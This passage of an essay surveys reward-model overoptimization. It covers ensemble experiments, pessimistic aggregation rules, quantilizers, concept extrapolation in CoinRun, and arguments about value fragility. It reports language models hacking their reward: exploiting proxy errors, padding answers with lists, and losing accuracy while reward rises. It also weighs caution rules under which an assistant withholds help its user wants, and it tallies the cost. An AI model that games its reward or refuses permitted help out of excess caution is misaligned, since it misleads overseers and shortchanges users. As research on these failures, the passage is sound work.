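The amount of comparison data limits how much optimization can improve answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and an answer that appears in none of them is average as far as anyone can tell, so the best anyone can do is pick the best of those 2M. If quality follows a bell curve, that answer is on average at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. Separately, the gain at a KL divergence of K is at most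 √(2K) standard deviations. Once K is well above log M, further optimization can add little quality and mostly risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold score across ten training runs, compared with 80.3 percent for a curve in √M. A curve in log M explained 99.0 percent, too close to distinguish the two logarithmic forms, but √log M fit significantly better for the larger proxies. The pattern held when they simulated inconsistent raters, which changed about a third of the labels.

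The researchers located each peak using the gold score. A developer with only the proxy would see its score keep rising past the peak. The theory still gives a rule of thumb, to keep K near log M, but it also depends on how well comparisons from one prompt carry over to others, which developers would have to estimate.

### Optimizing against five models at once

An answer that exploits an error in one reward model should score badly with another model that does not share the error. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with ensembles, groups of reward models whose scores they combined. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and most of their experiments used proxies with 44 million. The five models in each ensemble started from the same network, pretrained on a large body of text, and then trained on the same 46,000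 prompts. They differed only in random seed, which set the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the data.

Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores of several reward models: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance between the models. In some experiments they also deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons, because human raters disagree at about that rate.

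In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30 percent with clean labels and up to about 75 percent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, optimizing the ensemble's average score still led to overoptimization, but optimizing its lowest score or its average minus a variance penalty did not. In reinforcement learning, these last two methods reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty on KL divergence eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as large, which lowered the gold score considerably.

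The experiments also measured how much the reward models disagreed. When the language model was trained on their average score with clean labels, the variance between their scores nearly tripled. With noisy labels, the variance started higher and grew about 2.5 times, but adding the variance penalty limited the growth to about 20 percent. So optimizing the average led the language model to answers on which the reward models disagreed more, and the penalty largely kept it away from them, as the methods in the previous section aim to do.

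### Why the choice of members matters more than the rule

The five members in that experiment had the same pretraining, so they might have made the same mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, varied the pretraining too. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five networks from scratch with different seeds, then trained each one five times on each task's ratings, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that stay true to the source. People supplied the ratings for the first two.

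All 25 models did about equally well on ordinary test data. On the Reddit task, the largest ones agreed with the raters 71.4 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each chose the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one 43 percent of the time if they had the same pretraining and 26 percent of the time if they did not.

Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models. The table gives the share of Reddit posts for which the best-of-64 summary beat the language model's ordinary output, as evaluated by a larger reward model. With a single reward model, the share was 85.3 percent.

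| Aggregation rule | Members with the same pretraining | Members with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Average minus one standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Worst case | 86.8% | 88.3% |

Changing the members of the ensemble helped more than changing the rule for combining their scores, and the least cautious rule did best. This seems to contradict Coste and colleagues, but they searched through up to 12,500 answers, and averaging failed in their best-of-n test only when the labels were noisy. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the cautious rules did slightly better on this task when the reward models were small. So cautious rules probably help when individual members are unreliable and the search is long.

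Taking the worst case or the median also raised a problem with units. A reward model that learns only from comparisons can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing its predictions, so the lowest of the five scores would depend on arbitrary constants, as it did with the meal models. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a training term that pulled the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

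Under reinforcement learning, ensembles delayed overoptimization. With the smallest reward models on the assistant task, the evaluator's score for a single reward model fell from 1.43 to −0.35 as the KL penalty decreased from 0.1 to 0.025. For the averaged ensemble whose members had different pretraining, the score rose from 1.51 to 1.75 at a penalty of 0.05, then fell to 1.22 at 0.025.

### Errors that every member shares

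Some failures occurred with every ensemble. On the assistant task, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human ratings were lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the model's answers were. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. Summaries from models trained for accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. Language models trained against individual reward models drifted in the same directions, so averaging the reward models changed little.

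Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of reward models estimates uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but poorly far from its training data, where its members may all extrapolate wrongly in the same way. An optimizer tends to move to those regions.

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) calculate how shared error affects an ensemble. If J reward models each make errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the average error is σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J). When ρ is 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance as much as averaging about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of models reduces it more than two independent ones would.

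If the models' errors follow a bell curve and their average has variance v, the expected overrating of the highest-scoring of K candidates is at most √(2v log K). With σ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and 12,500 candidates, this bound is 3.4 for five models and 3.1 for a hundred. It would be 1.9 for five models with independent errors.

Disagreement between the models can't reveal the error they share. Suppose five reward models all give answer A a score of 8 and answer B a score of 5. The models may be right that A is better by 3 points, but they would give the same scores if A were worse by 1 point and all five overrated it by 4 because it is a neat list. Afrin and Shihab prove in general that adding any pattern to the true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Detecting shared error therefore requires evidence from outside the ensemble. Armstrong and Mindermann's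 result about planners and rewards has the same form.

Outside evidence has its own errors. If researchers use one stronger model as the standard, they can't distinguish noise in its scores from an error that all the ensemble's members share. Afrin and Shihab show that using two standards with independent errors, such as a program that checks the answer and a separate reward model, can remove this distortion. Eisenstein and colleagues had a version of this problem with their main evaluator, which had learned from the same ratings as the ensembles. They found more reward hacking when they replaced it with a language model that had not seen those ratings.

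### Newer results on disagreement and pessimism

Using models from different developers does not necessarily solve the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a language model to solve school maths problems from the verdicts of four models. One of the four was the language model itself, and the other three came from different families. The reward was the average log-probability that the four models assigned to answering "Yes" when asked about a solution. Accuracy improved at first, but with further training it fell while the reward continued to rise.

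This is a fairly strong negative result, because averaging logarithms is already somewhat pessimistic. If three models give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is about 0.75, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of 0.31. A low probability from one model could therefore have reduced the reward sharply.

Caution can also backfire when it applies only to part of the training. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models first trained conservatively on fixed data hacked their reward more when they continued to train on new outputs. In that later stage, the optimizer maximized the ensemble's average score and soon found answers that some of the reward models, but not all, scored too highly. The result suggests that early caution gives no lasting protection, but it doesn't count against using a worst-case rule in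 the later stage.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains against a proxy carry over to the true reward if the two are close on the original language model's answers, and derives how fast the proxy approaches the true reward as more reward models are averaged. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes replacing each score with a probability distribution over scores. One can then average over the distribution, as a Bayesian would, or guard against the worst distribution near it. The example of the ten meal models had the same two options, and the formula does not determine which to use.

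Much other recent work tries to reduce the memory and computation that pessimism requires, since training and running five large reward models takes a lot of both. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share most of one network and differ only in a small final part, and others that average the members' parameters into one model. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looks for an uncertainty estimate that developers can add to a reward model they have already trained. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) shows that a penalty on a single reward model can be equivalent to planning for the worst case, if the reward is a weighted sum of known features. These savings may make pessimism less effective, because ensemble members that share more of a network probably share more of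 its errors.

As of autumn 2026, ensembles gave partial protection, but errors shared by all members remained unsolved. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats reward hacking as decision-making with a misspecified model, and emphasizes that a reward model has to be reliable on the answers that optimization will lead to. Demski worried about this case, in which the true model may not be among the candidates.

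### What a gold standard takes for granted

In all the experiments with a gold model, the researchers supply a true V. The gold model gives every answer one score, and overoptimization means that this score goes down. The experiments show that an optimizer does better when it stays where several proxies agree, which supports the remedy. They can't show whether people have a V, because the gold model would have one even if people didn't.

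Gao and colleagues acknowledge part of this. Their experiments capture the gap between a reward model and the labels it learns from, but not the gap between the labels and what people intend. They mention labellers who choose an answer that only appears to match their intent, and cite Armstrong and Mindermann on the more philosophical difficulties. Aouad and colleagues also leave tests with human preferences to future work.

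The ensembles also imitate Steiner's acceptable models poorly. Members that differ only by random seed learn from the same ratings by the same method, so their disagreement comes mostly from chance in training. The psychologist and the fellow believer disagree about the praying woman because they interpret her life differently, and more records of her church attendance would not make them agree.

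The same goes for pessimism that rests on limited data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) chooses the response with the highest cautious estimate of its reward, and proves that the loss shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, so four times as much data halves it. This caution is right if more data leads to one answer, whereas Steiner's is for cases where it doesn't and the disagreement should remain however large n becomes.

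### An experiment without a gold standard

A direct test would need rival models of the same people and no gold model. Suppose researchers recruit several hundred retired people who use an AI assistant at home. For each person, they build one model from the offers of help the person accepts on the spot, another from what the person thinks of that help a month later, and a third from how the person spends the time the help saves. They keep only models that predict new, ordinary choices about equally well and that the person accepts as a fair description. They train several copies of each model with different seeds to measure how much disagreement comes from chance.

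The researchers then search harder and harder for weekly plans that score highly under one model, and they score the top plans with the other models. If the model-relative version of Goodhart's law is right, the other models' scores should rise and then fall, and they should fall sooner or further than the copies' scores.

This would test the restated law, but someone who believes in V could accept the result and say that two of the models were wrong. In a second stage, the researchers would therefore pick the plans on which the models disagree most and gather more evidence about them through trial weeks, discussion and further questions, in a random order for each participant. If people have settled values that this evidence reveals, groups of similar people should reach similar verdicts whatever the order. If Steiner is right, some disputes should remain, or end differently in different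 groups. Someone who believes in V could still call the remaining differences errors, but would have to explain why more evidence did not reduce them.

The experiment here that comes closest to the first stage is by Eisenstein and colleagues. Besides using a larger evaluator, they used the other reward models to score the answers that one reward model chose, so that test didn't treat any model's scores as the truth. The table shows the average scores for Reddit summaries with the largest reward models.

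| Candidates (n) | Score by the model that chose | Score by models with the same pretraining | Score by models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

When scored by the models with different pretraining, the chosen summaries gain about 76 percent as much as when scored by the choosing model, at every n in the table. Regressional Goodhart predicts a constant proportion like this. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that optimizing for one reward model does not improve the score from another. In this test the score did improve, but by less than the choosing model indicated. With up to 64 candidates, none of these results resemble the retired man's case, where more help was eventually bad according to one of his models.

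Reward models may agree less under harder optimization. Eisenstein and colleagues measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked new summaries during reinforcement learning on the same task. The similarity fell as training went on, most of all with a weak KL penalty, and it was lower for pairs with different pretraining. They also describe an earlier experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of a set of ratings, optimized a language model for one, and scored the results with both. Both scores improved, but a gap opened between them as the language model moved away from its starting point.

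Both experiments pooled the ratings of many people, so their reward models describe a crowd. The models learned only from people's choices between two answers. Nobody asked the raters which model described them better, or whether they wanted the lists.

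## What caution costs in capability

Any rule that keeps an AI where acceptable models of a person agree also forbids some actions that are good according to at least one of those models. We can calculate the resulting loss for the retired man, for whom x hours of help are worth x under model 1 and x − 0.1x² under model 2. The last column of the table shows what the AI would choose under each rule if a third model, x − x², were also acceptable.

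| Rule | Hours taken over | Value by model 1 | Value by model 2 | Hours with model 3 admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Product of gains | 6.7 | 6.7 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Worst case | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Agreement within 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.32 |

How much each rule gives up depends on which model we use to measure it. By model 1, the worst-case rule gives up 15 of a possible 20, but by model 2 it gives up nothing. The agreement limit gives up 19 by model 1 and 1.6 by model 2. It does worse than the worst-case rule by both models because it stops at one hour instead of five, and both models score five hours higher. The only reason to accept that loss is the suspicion that, under some other acceptable model nobody has written down, the score starts to fall sooner than it does under model 2.

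Model 3, a model of that kind, describes a man who likes his chores so much that half an hour of help is ideal. Admitting it cuts the worst-case choice from five hours to half an hour and the agreement limit from one hour to about 20 minutes. Even the average falls from ten hours to less than an hour and a half. So the amount of help lost to caution depends at least as much on which models the designers admit as on the rule they choose.

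There is some evidence against model 3, which gives an hour of help a value of zero, because the man has paid for an hour and was glad he did. Someone could defend the model by assuming that he enjoyed the helper's company and not the help, but this extra assumption makes the model more complex, which counts against it on Steiner's test. If the designers accept model 3 by mistake and use the worst-case rule, the man loses four and a half hours of help a week, which are worth 4.5 by model 1 and about 2 by model 2.

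### What a quantilizer can't find

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks from the top 1 percent of what some trusted group does, which is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of selection. Asking a hundred people from that group for one idea each and using the best gives roughly the same amount.

A quantilizer is useful when people already succeed fairly often. If chemists solve a certain kind of problem once in 50 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could solve it every time. But no action can be more than a hundred times as likely as it is for the chemists. If they would find a cure once in ten million attempts, the quantilizer would find it at most once in 100,000. To make success likely, designers would have to lower q to about one in ten million, which is 23 bits of selection. The guarantee would then allow up to ten million times the chemists' average hidden harm.

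Designers could instead divide the problem into ten steps and use a quantilizer with q = 0.01 for each, for 66 bits of optimization in total. However, if the harm comes from the combination of steps, the hundredfold limits on expected harm also multiply, to a factor of 10²⁰. Taylor's paper, announced by MIRI in 2015, presents quantilizers in its title only as an option "for limited optimization".

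### When every option is unfamiliar

With a tolerance of zero, the agreement rule would stop the assistant from helping the retired man at all, because models 1 and 2 agree exactly only at zero hours. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised the general form of this problem in the comments on *Goodhart: Endgame*, where he told Steiner that sometimes every option is unfamiliar. In that case, a strict rule against unfamiliar situations would leave an AI with nothing to do.

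Byrnes had also suggested that people trust their own future preferences in strange situations because they have no alternative, and that they might trust an AI for a similar reason if it thought in human-like ways. Steiner replied that he wouldn't trust his own evaluations in strange situations, especially not in ones chosen because his evaluations are weird in them. He would trust a good AI to look at such situations and then avoid them. Byrnes agreed that deliberately chosen situations are a serious problem.

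The two positions are compatible if we separate situations that are new because the world has changed from situations that are new because a search selected them. Suppose a town opens a kind of clinic that nobody has built before. Models of the residents may score it wrongly, but the scores are about as likely to be too low as too high. Suppose instead that an AI compares 200,000 possible clinics and builds the one that scores highest by one model. Because of the optimizer's curse, that score is probably too high. So Dearnaley's reason for caution, which grows stronger with the number of options, applies much more to the second clinic than to the first.

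Doing nothing can also lead to unfamiliar conditions. If an AI declines to develop a new antibiotic because nobody has lived with its effects, bacteria will keep becoming resistant to the old ones, and nobody has lived with the effects of that either. Suppose the acceptable models of the patients give developing the drug an average rating of 8 and going without it an average of 4, each with a standard deviation of 3. A rule that forbids any option with a standard deviation above 1 forbids both, and the AI will then probably do nothing, even though that is one of the forbidden options. A rule that subtracts the standard deviation from the average gives 5 to the drug and 1 to going without, so the AI develops the drug.

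A penalty on disagreement avoids the paralysis that a fixed limit causes, as long as the AI applies the same penalty to inaction. This requires the AI to predict what would happen without its help and evaluate the result under each model of the person. That is more work than assuming inaction is safe, but the assumption is wrong whenever things are getting worse on their own.

### Whether good worlds lie where the models break down

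Steiner concedes that avoiding unfamiliar conditions can be a serious drawback "if we want to make renovations to the galaxy". But he thinks we would not miss anything wonderful by being cautious, because there is no "indescribable heavenworld" in the strange states of the universe where models of people's preferences disagree.

If "indescribable" means that no acceptable model rates the world highly, his claim is almost true by definition, because he thinks a world can be good for people only if some acceptable model rates it highly. The claim is less obvious for a world that some acceptable models rate extremely highly and others rate badly. Such a world is easy to describe, and avoiding it is an enormous loss according to the models that rate it highly.

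The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses worlds of this kind in his 2024 essay *An Even Deeper Atheism*. He begins with a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, that value is fragile, meaning that a future shaped by values that lack just one important part of human values could be worth nothing. If the missing part were boredom, for example, people might spend eternity replaying one highly optimized experience. If it were concern for contact with reality, they might live in machines that give them pleasant illusions.

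Carlsmith reconstructs the argument for this as a case of extremal Goodhart. Once extreme optimization breaks the correlation between two utility functions, the best option under one may be no better under the other than a random option. A random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing to most people. Carlsmith says the argument isn't airtight, since it doesn't show when or why the correlation breaks down.

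Carlsmith then asks why the argument shouldn't apply between humans. Some of his friends would be happy with the endlessly repeated experience or with the illusions, so by Yudkowsky's standard their values would also ruin the future. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share the same track for several stops and then end on opposite sides of the map. Classical utilitarians want to maximize happiness and minimize suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. They agree about most ordinary cases, but at the extreme, classical utilitarians want a universe full of bliss and negative utilitarians want an empty one. People might come to agree if they reflected long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

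If he is right, Steiner has good reason to distrust a world that an AI has optimized hard for a single model, because the other models will probably rate it poorly. But by the classical utilitarian's values, a galaxy full of bliss is the best thing that could happen, so an AI that leaves the galaxy alone because the models disagree gives up nearly all the value there is. Steiner's claim that nothing wonderful is out there is false on at least one view that reasonable people hold. He could more easily defend the narrower claim that no single view should decide the matter.

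Two models with different best options don't necessarily conflict. A negative utilitarian, who counts only suffering, would rate a galaxy full of bliss and free of suffering as highly as an empty one. A utilitarian who also values bliss might disagree about how much risk of suffering to accept on the way there, but the blissful galaxy is perfect by both views. An optimizer that used only the negative view would not favor it over the empty one. An optimizer that used the worst case or the product of gains might find it, provided it measured the gains against a world that still contains suffering.

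Carlsmith's friends and Yudkowsky can't both have their way with the same galaxy, but they could divide it. If both sides value the galaxy in proportion to its size, each gets half of what it could have had, while a rule requiring agreement about every part would give both sides nothing. Carlsmith leans toward this kind of division. He thinks a great many people would produce a far better future than the worthless one in the argument, and that much of the problem comes from imagining one agent with complete power. At present, people with different values live together partly because checks and balances mean they never have to find out what the others would do with such power. He adds that balance is not enough, because people who care about good outcomes also need enough power to protect themselves.

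Some worlds may be good only according to models that nobody has yet. Models fitted to the lives of villagers in 1300 would have been little help in judging much of life in a city of ten million strangers, with anaesthetics and recorded music. Yet many people who live that way now would not go back. Steiner could accept this example, because people reached the modern city over many generations rather than being moved there on the basis of one model's high score. The region where today's models agree can therefore be much smaller than the region that people would eventually endorse, which is a reason to look for ways to enlarge the region of agreement.

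### Asking people

In *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)*, Roger Dearnaley argues that an AI capable of scientific research would have its own reason to enlarge this region. Scientists use many models that each work only within certain limits, such as one for atomic nuclei and another for ecosystems, so an AI that does good science must be able to tell when it is leaving a model's limits. If it is also trying to do what people want, it has to stay within the limits of its models of people. Once it has improved the world as far as those limits allow, it can do more only by learning more about what people want.

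Dearnaley thinks this caution could slow progress after AI systems match human researchers. The bottleneck might be surveying what people want from the new possibilities, rather than research or construction. He expects it would be much easier to learn what trade-offs people would accept for a cure for cancer than how an AI could take over the functions of government in a way they would accept.

We can estimate how much asking is worth for the retired man. If the designers admit all three models and use the worst-case rule, the assistant does half an hour of chores. If a few questions rule out model 3, it does five hours. This change is worth about 2 under model 2 and more under model 1, so the questions are worthwhile under both remaining models as long as the burden on him is less than 2.

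Asking him works less well when he has no settled view. Dearnaley describes research as eventually bringing one hypothesis close to certainty through evidence, but if Steiner is right, some disagreements between models of a person will remain however much evidence there is. The man's answer about the garden may then depend on how the assistant phrases the question. If the assistant treats that answer as a discovery, it will drop a model for no good reason. It could check by rewording the question. If his answers keep changing, it can still invite him to decide, as people choose a career without having had a preference all along. His answer is then a choice, and the assistant should be especially careful not to influence it.

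### Taking small steps that people can reverse

An assistant can also learn by trying things. Suppose it already does five hours of chores and offers to do a sixth for a month. The man will be better off by 1 under model 1 and worse off by 0.1 under model 2. The trial would do him little harm even if model 2 is right, and it tests a point where the models disagree about whether more help is good for him. Taking over all 20 hours at once would give clearer evidence, but he would be worse off by 22.5 under model 2.

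If he is glad to have the sixth hour, the designers can revise or drop model 2, and the assistant can offer a seventh. At one hour a month, reaching all 20 would take 15 months. For someone who believes model 1, that delay is the main drawback of the method.

Small steps give this protection only if people can reverse them. The man can take over the watering again, but he can't easily restore a garden that the assistant has paved over. Some technologies don't allow small trials at all. A gene drive, which spreads an engineered gene through a wild population, may be impossible to recall once released.

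People also change during a trial. After a year without gardening, the man may no longer be fit enough to go back to it, or he may have come to enjoy his free afternoons. If he had no settled view at the start, the trial may have created his preference, and a different order of trials might have created a different one. Steiner worried about this kind of change, in which someone accepts each step and ends up unrecognizable. Keeping the steps reversible leaves the man free to decide later, but it can't show what he wanted all along if he had no settled view at the start.

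### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong's method, concept extrapolation, begins where a concept has splintered and aims to extend it sensibly to the new situation. He gives examples from physics in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview. The concept of energy survived the change to relativity with only one real successor. Temperature has at least two, because physicists now define it in terms of energy and entropy, while people still use the word for how hot or cold they feel.

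Armstrong also gives a moral example. The American Declaration of Independence held it self-evident that all men are created equal, and that idea led fairly directly to votes for women, even though its authors did not intend that. He denies that human value has a true essence for such changes to approach. He concludes that there is no proof that extrapolation must succeed or that it must fail, so people need to try it and see.

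In practice, an AI first has to generate several candidate extensions of its goal. Armstrong illustrates this with images that show either a handwritten zero above another zero or a handwritten one above another one. An AI that learns to label them could be using the top digit, the bottom digit or a single curve in either. If it then sees unlabelled images of a zero above a one, it learns that the top and bottom digits can differ, so it should consider a separate extension for each. If the images instead mixed the left half of one digit with the right half of another, the AI would need different candidates.

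A concept could split in countless ways, and an AI that guarded against all of them would do nothing. It only needs to consider the splits that its new situation causes, which helps limit how much capability it loses to caution.

After that, the AI has to choose among the candidates or combine them. Armstrong thinks people pay too much attention to this stage. If an AI is unsure whether people want videos of happy humans or actual happy humans, he says, most of the problem is already solved, because one of its candidates is right. He regards asking a human to choose as a stopgap that won't work with AI systems much smarter than people.

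Armstrong also suggests combining the candidates conservatively, for example by adding up the logarithms of their values. Maximizing that sum is the same as choosing the largest product of gains, the rule that gave the retired man 6.7 hours of help. Armstrong expects such mixtures to work fairly well because people usually have diminishing returns. He thinks the question of how many human lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth has no defined answer for people who haven't worked one out. But most of the answers people might give don't lead to a world without art or a world without people.

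The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raises a case where conservative mixing fails. Suppose that under one extension of a man's wishes, he always wants more money in his bank account, and under another, he wants more until a certain date and less afterwards. After that date, nothing is good under both, so there is nothing to combine. Armstrong accepts that the method doesn't work for directly opposed values. He says it would be easy to combine human flourishing with a goal of making paperclips, but very difficult to combine it with a goal of extreme suffering.

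For the bank account, Armstrong answers that a wish to reverse one's preferences on a certain date should leave some trace in what a person does or says. Without such evidence, an AI should ignore the possibility, much as scientists ignore the possibility that a law of nature will reverse tomorrow. People would also say, if asked, that they don't want their values to flip for no reason. This seems right, but as he acknowledges in the interview, it relies on an assumption about how statements reveal preferences, and he has shown that observation can't supply assumptions of that kind.

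### What the experiments on concept extrapolation show

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested the method on a simple platform game (unrelated to the boat race in CoastRunners). The player starts at the left of each level and has to collect a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. During training the coin was always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward. The researchers then placed the coin at random positions and counted how often each agent collected it in 50,000 new levels.

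| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Baseline that moves right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Agent that maximizes the average of two candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| Agent whose reward a human picked from the two candidates | 71.70% |

The standard agent hardly beat the baseline. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay behind it, which suggests it had learned to go right and got coins only when they were in its path.

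The other two agents explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward. An algorithm compared what they saw with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. The more cautious agent maximized the average of the two. For the last agent, a human could choose the correct reward by looking at one image of success under each candidate, which provides one bit of information. That agent then trained on the chosen reward for 100,000 more steps.

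The cautious agent did about 6 percentage points worse than the agent that received the human's answer, which is one measure of the capability lost to caution. It still did better than the standard agent because the two candidates don't conflict. An agent can pick up the coin and then keep going right. If getting the coin had meant never reaching the end of the level, averaging would probably have done much worse.

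These results come from one game with one change to the levels, and the algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers can't check how it found the right candidate. Even the best agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Armstrong and colleagues describe the challenge as solved without new reward information, which is true of the game itself, but the human's choice supplied some.

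Varying the training data can also work. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of each level learned to find them anywhere in a level. This is an easier solution when designers can guess which features will stop occurring together after training. It is less useful for the retired man, because nobody can collect examples of how he reacts to a life he hasn't lived.

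The experiments also leave out the hardest case, in which people have no settled view of what they want. Everyone involved knew that the point of the game was the coin. Without a settled view, an AI may find several good extensions of people's values, none of which is the one they meant. Armstrong would then rely on conservative mixing or on people's meta-preferences about how to extend their values. He considers legal equality a successful extrapolation of many vague and inconsistent feelings about fairness, but says that people starting again from those feelings might not arrive at anything close to it.

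Armstrong mentions another option, keeping the concept from breaking. Human rights have been fairly easy to extend because a clear line separates humans from other animals. If Neanderthals were still alive in large numbers, the line would be harder to draw. He says people could define the boundary broadly, or decide not to create beings that would blur it. The second choice means those beings never exist, which some acceptable models might count as a serious loss.

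### Competition between developers

Developers who accept less capable systems for the sake of caution may lose ground to those who don't. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that he saw no way for everyone to retreat to solving only "safe weak problems". A cautious developer would then give up useful abilities without removing the danger, because someone else would build the more capable system. In the retired man's case, a company whose assistant stops at five hours would compete with one whose assistant offers 20, and many customers would choose the second before finding out whether they liked that much.

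Dearnaley is more hopeful, because he treats some caution as part of competence. An AI that relied on its models beyond their limits would make bad predictions in chemistry or engineering, so competition should favour systems that account for those limits. He hopes the same skill will carry over to models of people.

That may not happen, because mistakes about values have different consequences for a developer. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says reality "hits back" against wrong predictions, but not in the same way against wrong goals. If an AI is wrong about a chemical reaction, the experiment fails and the developer has to fix the model. If it takes over all 20 hours of the retired man's chores, everything works as intended, and the company may not hear about the problem unless he complains or cancels. Competition could therefore produce systems that are careful about chemistry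 but not about what people want.
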